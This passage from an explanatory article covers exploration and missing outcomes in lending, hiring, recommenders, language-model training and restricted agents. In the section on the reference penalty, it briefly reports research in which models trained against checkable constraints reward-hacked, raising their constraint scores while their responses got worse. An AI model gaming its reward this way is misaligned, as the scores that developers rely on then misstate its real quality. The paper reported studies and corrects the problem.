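*Hidden Tails* applies this to the average loss among the worst-predicted cases, such as the worst 5%. The ranges are exact because every value inside them is consistent with the records and the limit. A certificate also needs a margin for sampling error. In simulations, the average width of the certified range was 0.614 with 1,000 records and 0.147 with 100,000. Ambiguity accounted for 0.095 of that width, which more records could not have reduced.

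Mansouri tested the method on loans with known outcomes by hiding about 55% of the outcomes. Whether an outcome was hidden depended partly on whether the borrower had defaulted, with a true Γ of 3. In 60 comparisons between pairs of models on the worst 5% of cases, the method with Γ set to 3 ranked 37 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes no hidden differences, it ranked every pair but made 16 errors in 120 comparisons covering the worst 5% and worst 10% of cases. These rankings used estimated ranges with no margin for sampling error, and such ranges contained a model's true loss in only 11 to 14 of 20 trials, even with the correct Γ. Adding a margin based on how much the estimates varied between parts of the data raised this to 19 or 20.

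The choice of applicants also mattered in real data. Mansouri analyzed 390,644 applications that LendingClub, an online lender, received in 2012. Only 53,367 of them had led to loans with known outcomes. Of three models, the one that gave extra weight to defaults performed best on those loans, but it came last when Mansouri estimated the models' losses for all applicants with Γ set to 1. However, LendingClub had made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660, so for nearly half the applicants the estimate depends on extending a model beyond its data.

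### Choosing which outcomes to recover

Some hidden outcomes can be recovered later at a cost. A hospital may not know what happened to a patient who went elsewhere for treatment, for example, but it can search other hospitals' records. *Hidden Tails* ranks such cases by how much ambiguity each would remove for its cost:

(width of the possible range of outcome rates) × (difference in loss between the two outcomes) / (cost of finding out)

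The assessment counts only the part of each loss above the cutoff for the worst cases. Suppose a model's loss is the squared difference between its predicted probability of default and the outcome, coded as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. If the model predicts a 90% chance of default, the loss is 0.01 if the borrower defaults and 0.81 if they repay, so the outcome matters a great deal. If it predicts 50%, the loss is 0.25 either way, and learning the outcome would not change the assessment. An auditor who checks the cases where the model is least certain would therefore waste much of the effort.

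In the test with hidden loan outcomes, recovering about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. These figures are for a fixed model and cutoff for the worst cases. In another test, the model was retrained after each batch of recovered outcomes, and the width of its range fell from 0.097 to 0.035. The final model had slightly lower loss on the worst cases, but slightly higher average loss, than the final model under random recovery.

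A narrow range is weak evidence of a model's quality. A model that predicts 50% for every borrower has a loss of exactly 0.25 in every case, so there is no ambiguity to remove. Its loss on the worst cases was far lower than that of the trained models (about 0.85), but its average loss was much higher than theirs (about 0.135).

The audit works only for outcomes that exist somewhere. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment to look up, so the bank can learn more only from loans that it or another lender has made to similar people.

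### Strict and lenient decision-makers

People in the same organization often approve different shares of cases, and these differences can supply some of the missing outcomes without an experiment. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random. Out of 1,000 applicants each, a lenient officer approves 900 and a strict one approves 700. The bank wants to know whether a model would choose better than the strict officer.

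It can start with the lenient officer's 900 loans and remove the 200 the model rates riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all known. If 35 of those borrowers defaulted, compared with 56 of the strict officer's 700, the model chose better at the same approval rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison and called it contraction.

The comparison depends on random assignment. If the lenient officer handled safer applicants, the lower default rate might have nothing to do with the model. The comparison also gives no information about the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. The model might have approved some of them, so the comparison works best when at least one officer approves nearly everyone.

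### Exploration in hiring

Li and colleagues used differences between recruiters to help evaluate an algorithm that explores. Their data covered 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company, which had interviewed about 5.5% of the applicants. The researchers trained two algorithms on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then ran both on later applications in rounds of 100, retraining after each round.

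One algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The other used an upper confidence bound:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other features are unusual in the training data.

| Method of choosing interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
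|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Highest prediction | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction plus uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploring produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than always choosing the highest prediction. Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters, so in this case the company could have explored and still improved its results. The algorithm that didn't explore gave far fewer interviews to groups with few past hires to learn from.

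The later applications covered only about 16 months, and Li and colleagues found no clear sign that either algorithm improved with experience over that period. To study learning, they simulated Black applicants becoming steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner because it was already selecting more of them for interviews, though the other algorithm eventually caught up. When they instead simulated a decline in a minority group's quality, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

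The hiring rates in the table are estimates, because the algorithms chose many people whom the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated these people's outcomes by weighting interviewed applicants with similar resumes. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted good candidates using information that the algorithms lacked. The researchers could test this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others, and one at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could recognize hidden quality, applicants passed by strict recruiters should have been hired more often than those passed by lenient ones, but they weren't.

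The researchers also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. This analysis assumes that strict and lenient recruiters would rank applicants in much the same order and differ only in the cutoff they use for granting an interview. The data were broadly consistent with this assumption.

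Some questions would need a live trial. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theater majors and the company had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. Hiring decisions also reflect managers' opinions, which may be biased. Only 296 people in the training data had job performance ratings, so there is little evidence about how well the algorithm's chosen applicants would have done the job.

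The algorithm also used race, ethnicity and gender, which may be illegal. When the researchers removed this information, the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than the share under the recruiters. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

### Lending below the cutoff

A bank can explore by lending to some applicants its model would refuse. Suppose it wants to certify that more than 90% of the wrongly refused group from the first example would repay. If the true rate is 95%, the lower bound on the repayment rate must be within five percentage points of the true rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 600 loans. Those loans would earn $30,000, and each additional 1,000 loans would earn $50,000. If the true rate is 85%, the trial would lose $30,000 and 90 borrowers would default.

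Those borrowers are harmed too, since a default can damage their credit records and make later borrowing harder. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, lending to someone who would probably default lowers that person's credit score. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the harm a trial does. If it counts only defaults, it will also overlook the people who were never given loans they could have repaid.

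The simplest form of exploration replaces the strict cutoff with some randomness. Valdrighi and colleagues cite 2020 research by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, which found that a strict cutoff can lead to poor decisions even when the population never changes, and that randomized decisions can improve both profit and fairness. Unrestricted randomization is expensive, though, because it approves some applicants who have almost no chance of repaying.

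In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) limit the risk by adding a floor. The lender approves everyone above the cutoff, approves applicants between the floor and the cutoff with some probability, and refuses everyone below the floor. After each batch of outcomes, it updates its estimates, the cutoff and the floor. It makes fewer exploratory loans as the estimates improve.

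They prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because it never sees the people with low scores in either group. Its cutoff can then be too high. Exploring above a floor corrects the estimates, even though the lender still learns nothing about applicants below the floor. This works because the method assumes that the distribution of scores has a known, single-peaked shape and only its position is unknown. The lender can then check whether the recorded scores fall where the estimated position implies. If the shape is wrong, the proof no longer applies.

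In simulations, exploring without a floor corrected the estimates faster and made fewer wrong decisions overall. But when the researchers gave more weight to mistakes about applicants further from the cutoff, the version with a floor did better. A floor is most useful, then, when the weakest applicants would cause much larger losses than those just below the cutoff. A floor also doesn't guarantee enough evidence. In a test on US census data, one group included only 1,080 people with the favorable outcome, too few to correct the estimate.

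Lenders can test borrowers more cheaply with small loans, but the results are less informative because someone who would default on a large loan may still repay a small one. Yang and colleagues assumed in their simulations that half of such borrowers would repay the small loan. The estimates improved more slowly with small loans, but the total loss was lower.

The proof that small loans are better covers a lender that explores in one period and uses the results in the next. If full-size trial loans lose money on average, the proof holds only if the second period has fewer applicants than the first. Most lenders expect to use what they learn for much longer, which makes accurate information more valuable. A large bank may therefore do better by making full-size loans to fewer people, although the theorem doesn't settle this.

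Randomization also means that two people with identical records can get different answers. Applicants may reasonably object, particularly if the lender doesn't tell them. But without some approvals below the cutoff, a lender can't check whether its existing policy is fair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this for several common measures of fairness, including equality of opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group.

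Suppose two groups each include 100 people who would repay a loan, and the bank approves 90 of them in one group and 30 in the other. The bank's records of repaid loans include only people it approved, so the approval rate among people known to repay is 100% in both groups. It would be 100% under any policy that approved at least one person who would repay from each group.

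## Recommendation: items never shown are never learned about

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or songs to show each person. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a loop in which the service records what people do, trains a model on those records, and uses the model to decide what to show next. People can only click on what they see, so each round of recommendations limits what the next round of training data can contain.

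A video that nobody sees leaves the same kind of gap in the records as a refused loan. But the bank in the earlier example lost $900 on each default, while most people who get a poor recommendation lose only a few seconds, so fear of harm explains less of the problem here. Many recommenders rank items by the response they expect right away, such as a click or a purchase. A new item loses its place whenever its expected response is slightly lower than a competing item's, even if the system applies no penalty for uncertainty.

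Click and purchase records can also make unseen items look worse than they are. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, note that these records usually contain a 1 for each item a person chose and nothing for the rest. A blank may mean that the person disliked the item or never saw it. Engineers who count every blank as a dislike make the same mistake as a bank that counts every refused applicant as a default.

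### One new video and one established video

Suppose a video service can recommend one of two videos. It has shown the established video 50,000 times, and 10% of viewers liked it. It has shown the new video 20 times, and only one viewer liked it, although 15% of all viewers would. Such a video gets at most one like from 20 viewers about 18% of the time.

The service picks the established video because it has the higher average. The table uses the same 95% bounds as the router example.

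| Video | Displays | Likes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, now | 50,000 | 5,000 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| New, now | 20 | 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Established, 50,000 displays later | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| New, 50,000 displays later | 20 | 1 | 0% | 32% |

On a real service the new video would move down a list instead of disappearing. The effect is similar, because people mostly look at the top of a list and trust what they find there.

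Each trial of a new video loses few likes, but most new videos aren't better than the established one. Suppose 1,000 new videos arrive, and ten would please 15% of viewers while the rest would please only 4%. Showing each one 100 times in place of the established video loses about 5,900 likes. If the trials identify the ten good videos, each later display of one gains an average of 0.05 likes, and the service recovers its loss after about 118,000 displays. A large service would reach that number quickly, but an engineer who looked only at likes during the trials would conclude that they had failed.

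The simplest way to run such trials is to show random items to some visitors, as Yahoo did with the front-page articles described earlier. That works for a short list of articles. But if a service with a billion videos makes 10 billion recommendations a day and uses 1% of them to show randomly chosen videos, each video gets about one such display every ten days. Large services therefore have to choose which uncertain items to try.

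### Two years of the loop in simulation

Outside researchers can rarely follow a commercial recommender for years, so they often simulate one. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. They ran eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years, retraining them monthly. For each choice, a simulated person had a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of picking from a list of 20 recommendations, and otherwise chose for themselves.

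The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. They calculated it for each person and for everyone's consumption combined. Individual consumption can become more even while combined consumption becomes more concentrated, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose ten people each buy eight units of a different favorite product and two of coffee, which gives each person a Gini coefficient of 0.3. If a recommender then leads them all to buy five units of coffee and five of tea, each person's coefficient falls to 0, but the shop now sells two products instead of eleven.

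Barlacchi and colleagues found part of this pattern when they compared results across adoption rates at the end of the two years. On the Amazon data, the diversity of individual customers' purchases changed little, while combined purchases generally became more concentrated. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the coefficient for combined purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products under that algorithm, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of every other product, in one case by 86%. Three algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between two customers' purchases. On the Last.fm data, higher adoption made individual listening much more even and changed combined listening only mildly.

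At any fixed adoption rate, however, individual consumption became steadily more concentrated over the two years, with every algorithm and on both datasets. People who relied more on recommendations started with more even consumption, but it narrowed in much the same way as everyone else's. Comparing adoption rates at a single date does not show this narrowing.

Recommendations may not be the main cause of the decline, since it was similar at every adoption rate. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items they already consumed often or items popular with everyone, which could narrow their consumption too. Also, the Gini coefficient measures evenness rather than discovery. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm users mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already knew.

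The choice of algorithm made a large difference. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, moved some demand toward niche products on Amazon and brought niche artists new listeners on Last.fm.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Companies usually use an A/B test to decide whether to change a recommender. The test randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why these tests often make exploration look useless or harmful. Both groups choose from the same catalog, so anything the service learns about a video from one group also changes what the other group sees.

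Suppose exploring reduces viewing by 1%, because some of the videos it tries are poor, but later adds 3% through the good videos it discovers. The ranking model recommends those videos to both groups. Viewing rises by 2% in the exploring group and by 3% in the other, so the test shows a 1% loss even though exploring increased viewing in both groups.

A small test also leads to too little discovery. If 100 million users are each shown one exploratory video a day and there are 10 million new videos, each video gets ten displays a day. If only 5% of those users explore the same catalog, each video gets one display every two days, which may be too few to discover anything.

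Su and colleagues solve both problems by splitting the videos as well as the users. They assign 5% of users and 5% of videos to each version, and show those users only those videos. Discoveries can't leak to the other group, and each new video gets as many exploratory displays as it would if the whole service explored. They often keep all of a creator's videos in the same group, since one video's success can affect the others.

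The researchers also needed a measure that exploration couldn't inflate just by showing a video more often. A video no longer qualifies for extra exposure once it has received a set number of positive interactions. They then count how many videos receive more than a certain number of further positive interactions within a fixed period.

### What the live experiments found

Su and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, ran these tests on a short-video service with billions of users. The exploring version reserved some places for new or little-watched videos similar to those the user had watched. The other version ranked everything as usual.

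| Positive interactions after extra exposure ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

The increase was about 50% even for the biggest hits, so the ordinary ranking had been missing videos with very wide appeal. The one-week differences also grew over time because creators in the exploring group began to make more videos that succeeded, a response nobody could have predicted from the old system's logs.

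New hits may take attention from old ones, so increasing the number of successful videos may not make viewers happier. To check, Su and colleagues ran a four-week experiment in which they hid a random share of the catalog from each user in one group. They nominated extra videos so that the ranking model still had as many candidates. The number of satisfied daily users, which they predicted from survey data, fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in the number of successful videos, and the loss grew over time. They infer that a larger pool of successful videos would raise satisfaction, at least up to some limit. The evidence is indirect because hiding random videos also removes established favorites, so it isn't quite the reverse of discovering new ones.

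Another of their experiments tests the feedback loop more directly. They trained one ranking model only on records from users who received exploratory recommendations and another only on records from users who didn't. They then ran both models in the same non-exploring system, so they differed only in their training data. The model trained on exploratory data produced higher satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. An ordinary A/B test can't detect this benefit because both versions normally learn from the same pool of records. The result measures the benefit of the exploratory data but doesn't subtract any losses to the users who provided it.

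Exploration may not require an immediate loss. Su and colleagues also tried a milder method called Thompson sampling, which adds random variation to each video's ranking score so that uncertain videos occasionally rank first. The amount of variation depends on the same kind of feature-based uncertainty that pessimistic value iteration subtracts as a penalty. The model's uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, as it should be.

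The researchers ran this version for six weeks in an ordinary A/B test, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. In a separate test that split both users and videos, the number of videos passing the one-week thresholds rose by 5% to 6%, far less than with reserved places. Su and colleagues suggest that users of this service particularly like fresh videos, so the immediate gain might not carry over to a service where people prefer familiar things.

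### Learning a ranking from old logs

A service can also try to learn more from the records it already has. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how YouTube used importance weighting in one of the systems that nominate videos for recommendation. In live use, the weighting nearly tripled nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks.

YouTube also had to allow for showing several videos at once. If a policy draws K videos independently and gives one of them probability p on each draw, that video appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The learning algorithm multiplies each update by the rate at which this chance rises with p, which is

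K · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 10, the multiplier is about 9.9 for a video with a probability of 0.1% and about 0.02 for one with a probability of 50%. The algorithm therefore does little to raise the probability of a video that is already almost certain to be shown, and promotes other promising videos instead. According to Rawat, this change raised watch time by 0.85%.

Engineers often cap large importance weights to reduce noise. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) shows how a badly chosen cap can leave the new policy identical to the old one. The example has 100 actions. Action 1 earns a reward 10% of the time, and each later action earns one slightly less often. The old policy takes action 50 in 95% of cases and divides the remaining 5% equally among the other actions. Action 50 earns a reward 5.1% of the time.

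Each rare action needs a weight of 1,980 to correct for how seldom the old policy took it. With a cap of 100, the expected estimate for action 1 falls from 0.10 to 0.005, while the estimate for action 50 stays at 0.051. The learner therefore keeps choosing action 50, although action 1 is nearly twice as good. Removing the cap is also risky, because each rare action appears only about 25 times in 50,000 records. A rare action that happened to succeed six times would get an estimate of 0.24, more than twice what the best action earns.

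Aouali's alternative divides by the old policy's probability raised to a power α between 0 and 1. An α of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and lower values shrink large weights smoothly. This method still needs careful tuning. With α at 0.94, the expected estimate for action 1 is 0.063, which is enough to beat action 50, but with α at 0.90 it is 0.047, and the learner would again stay with the old choice. In tests on image datasets converted into decision logs, Aouali found that the choice of uncertainty penalty affected the learned policy more than the method of shrinking the weights.

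With very large catalogs, training itself became the main difficulty. On datasets with between 60,000 and a million items, small changes in training settings could make importance-weighted methods fail. A simpler group of methods trained reliably and produced better policies. One of them makes each logged choice more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. With unlimited data, the new policy's probabilities are proportional to

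old probability × average reward

so the old policy's preferences carry over. Suppose the old policy shows item A 90% of the time and item B 10%, and B gets twice as many likes per display. The new policy shows B only 18% of the time. If the service repeatedly deploys the new policy and retrains on its records, B's share rises to 31%, 47% and then 64%.

A variant also divides by the old probability, unless that probability is below a cutoff. It would raise B's share to 67% in one round, but it still favors common items over those below the cutoff. In Aouali's tests, learning also became more stable and gave better results when the policy could choose only items that the old policy might have shown. But that restriction would permanently exclude any item the old policy could not have shown. All these tests used existing datasets, so they don't show how live users would respond or what a service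 could learn from new data.

### A notification system that learned from its own decisions

Facebook's experience with phone notifications shows how much new data can matter. For each possible notification, the software either sends it or drops it. The old system predicted immediate responses, such as clicks. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a replacement that also estimates the effect on later activity. It learns a value Q for each action, with a penalty for sending, and sends the notification if

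sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

where the sigmoid function converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Unlike an unseen video, a dropped notification still produces useful data, because Facebook can record whether the person becomes active anyway. The engineers automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the new policy couldn't gain much just by sending more.

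The first version learned entirely from the old system's records, and in a live A/B test it initially performed about the same as the old system. The engineers then retrained it every day on data from people who received its decisions, and kept some exploration in those decisions. It soon overtook the old system. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to better estimates for actions that the old system had rarely or never taken in similar situations. Once the new policy took those actions itself, retraining on the results could correct its estimates.

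The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration. The daily updates also gave the policy more data and more recent data, either of which could have helped. Isolating the effect of exploration would have required another version, retrained just as often but without exploratory choices. Still, if Facebook had judged the policy on its first few days, it might have rejected it before the later data existed.

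## Language models and agents under restriction

Facebook's notification software improved after engineers retrained it on the results of its own decisions. Developers train language models, which write text in response to a request (the prompt), in much the same way. The model writes several responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version, the *reference model*. The penalty protects against errors in the scores, but it also discourages good responses that the reference model rarely writes.

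### How the reference penalty works

Let r(x,y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model write it. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give the solution:

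π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference probability multiplies an exponential of the reward, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however good it is. Even as β shrinks toward zero, the solution only concentrates on the best responses that the reference model can already write, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

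Suppose the reference model writes one response once in a million attempts and another almost every time. Training makes them equally likely only if the exponential makes up a factor of a million:

exp(Δr / β) = 1,000,000, so Δr = β · ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β

where Δr is the rare response's advantage in reward. The table assumes that the rare response is the only correct one, with a reward of 1, and that every other response earns 0.

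| Penalty weight β | Advantage needed for equal probability | Correct response's probability in the ideal solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 99.8% |

Kim and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. In this example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the model nearly always give a response that it seldom gave before.

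A probability of one in a million is ordinary for a long answer. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each step right a quarter of the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts.

### What the penalty protects

The penalty resembles pessimism in offline learning, but it depends on how often the reference model writes a response, not on how much evidence there is about that response's quality. Removing it can make responses worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained models to satisfy constraints that a program could check. With a weak penalty, the models satisfied more constraints but wrote worse responses. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05 restored the original quality, but the constraint score then rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. The paper's alternative, which corrects the reward, improved both measures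 over the starting model.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) found a similar trade-off in mathematics. Training without the penalty produced larger gains but preserved less of the model's factual accuracy and calibration.

Some developers now vary the penalty or drop it. The method in *expo* (2026) loosens the penalty when the model fails on a batch of problems and tightens it when the model succeeds. Another approach is to train in rounds, with each new model as the reference for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k ideal rounds are equivalent to one round with a weight of β/k. In the table above, two rounds at 0.1 would therefore raise the correct response to 99.8%. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference achieved a higher true reward than lowering β, which the formula doesn't explain. Kim and colleagues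 warn that repeating the process indefinitely makes the model give only its highest-scoring response.

### Training can reward only what the model writes

The formula describes ideal training, but in practice the model has to write a response before anyone can score it. If it writes 64 responses to a question, a one-in-a-million answer has about a 0.006% chance of appearing. The model would have to write about three million responses to have a 95% chance of producing that answer at least once.

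Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well the reference model covers the best penalized policy. Their coefficient, C, works like the concentrability coefficient, with whole responses in place of states and actions. A method that simply samples from the current model can need on the order of

min{ C, exp(R_max / β) }

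scored responses, where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the example with β at 0.05, that is about a million.

A method that deliberately seeks informative responses can avoid needing this many scores. Foster and colleagues prove, however, that any method in their framework must still draw about that many samples from the model in the worst case. Exploration can therefore greatly reduce human scoring without reducing computation. Under further assumptions, exploring step by step also reduces computation, because coverage then matters at each step instead of over the whole response. In the ten-step proof, the coefficient would be about four per step instead of a million for the whole proof.

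Developers can also help the model produce rare answers. In *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a second model checks the first one's work as it writes, replaces a mistaken passage with a short correction, and lets the first model continue. If every correct next word has at least a 1% chance, two one-word corrections can make an answer up to 10,000 times more likely. On mathematics and programming problems, training with these corrections beat the strongest competing method by up to 9.44 percentage points. Moderate correction worked best, since the model learns poorly from text that differs too much from its own.

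Ordinary measures of training progress can miss a loss of coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a system to succeed when it writes N responses and keeps the best. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, overall fit to the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. This can happen because overall fit is an average, which can improve even as a few good responses become very unlikely.

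### Fresh responses or a fixed dataset

Many developers train on preferences, in which a person or program picks the better of two responses. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring response a to response b is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

so a reward advantage of 1 means that a wins about 73% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to fit such choices without building a separate model of the reward. Developers can run it on a fixed set of comparisons, or have the latest model write new responses for comparison in each round.

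Kim and colleagues prove that fresh responses can greatly reduce the number of comparisons required. If C is the coverage coefficient for their setting, ε the acceptable error and R the largest distance between the starting model and the target, the requirements are roughly

- C / ε² for a fixed dataset in the worst case
- the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R/ε) for fresh responses.

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the fixed dataset requires a million comparisons and fresh sampling requires about 39,000, ignoring constants. Each update moves the model closer to the target, so its next responses are more informative. The lower-bound rule in the router example, by contrast, kept recording the same repair. The first batch must still contain about C comparisons, so fresh sampling doesn't help with a response that the model almost never writes.

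Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half the responses from the current model and half from a distribution chosen in advance to be informative. In their linear model, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Giving every response some chance of appearing doesn't ensure strong guarantees. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that guarantees can remain weak when the comparisons contain little information about some of the features that determine the reward.

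Training on fresh responses also works better in experiments. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained offline, semi-online and online versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The offline version learned only from responses written by the starting model. The semi-online version in the table wrote new responses with an updated model every ten training steps, and the online versions did so at every step. GRPO, another training method, compares each response's score with the average for its group.

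| Training | Correct on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following. On mathematics, updating the model only every 100 steps worked just as well as updating it more often, scoring 58.9%. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from occasional updates, which matters when each new model needs safety checks before use.

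### Does training extend a model's abilities?

If training mostly raises the probability of answers that the model could already write, the reference model limits what the trained model can learn. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If training only makes the model more reliable, pass@1 should rise, while pass@k for large k should stay about the same.

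*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in models trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the set of problems they could solve with many attempts often shrank. Learning from a stronger model's answers did introduce new reasoning patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter model. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

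Other results, by contrast, suggest that training can give a model new abilities. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that a training curriculum designed around the base model's limits raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it slightly. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. That alone doesn't show a new ability, because raising the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40% would have the same effect. Sixteen attempts at 5% succeed at least once 56% of the time, and two attempts at 40% do so 64% of the time.

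Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave agents 64 attempts at each problem. Some problems required two searches, with the second depending on what the first found. Of 100 such problems, agents trained by trial and error could solve five that they couldn't before, and lost the ability to solve one. Agents trained on expert examples of the same problems gained three and lost seven.

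The first comparison is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Of the mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable. The comparison between the two kinds of training is stronger evidence. Of the ten linked-search problems that only one of the two agents could solve, the agent trained by trial and error solved nine.

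The results seem to depend on the starting model. In the experiments in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the base model had the separate skills for a task but had not learned to combine them, and training taught it combinations that transferred to new problems. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), results also depend on the type of task and the length of training, since longer training can raise the probability of rare successes.

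No number of failed attempts can prove that a model was unable to solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Whether training created an ability or made a very rare one common may not matter to a user, but it matters to a developer, because the second kind of progress can stop when the reference model never writes the answer.

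### What refusals and withheld tools leave unrecorded

Restricting a deployed model creates a similar gap in the evidence. Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 questions about handling dangerous chemicals. The log of refusals would be the same whether answers would have helped 990 people work safely and ten do harm, or 500 do each.

The developer can recover part of the missing evidence by having the model write answers without sending them. Experts can check whether those answers are accurate or dangerous, but they can't see what the user would have done with them. If an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has no permission to delete files, its log can't show which files it would have deleted. The developer could learn some of this by running the agent on a copy of the system, as long as the copy reacts as the real one would.

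Li studied the problem in September 2026 with eleven simulated office tools for reading documents, closing support tickets and giving customers discounts. A filter removed every action the agent had no permission to take. The logging policy then usually chose the cheapest permitted tool, but 30% of the time it picked at random from the permitted options.

Logs may contain no evidence about a tool even when an agent is allowed to use it. In one set of five runs, the logging policy never used three permitted tools. A set of hand-written rules relied on some of them, so the logs couldn't establish how well the rules worked. Because the tasks were simulated, Li could run every policy to find out. The rules scored 0.497, while the best policy learned from the logs scored 0.363. When the logs included the missing tools, the best learned policy scored 0.512. A company with only the first set of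 logs could not have known that its rules were better than the learned policies, or that a better learned policy was possible.

As explained earlier, untried actions cancel out of a comparison when both policies use them alike. Otherwise, the logs give only a range for the difference, with a width of

(highest outcome − lowest outcome) × average Σ |π(a|x) − π₀(a|x)|

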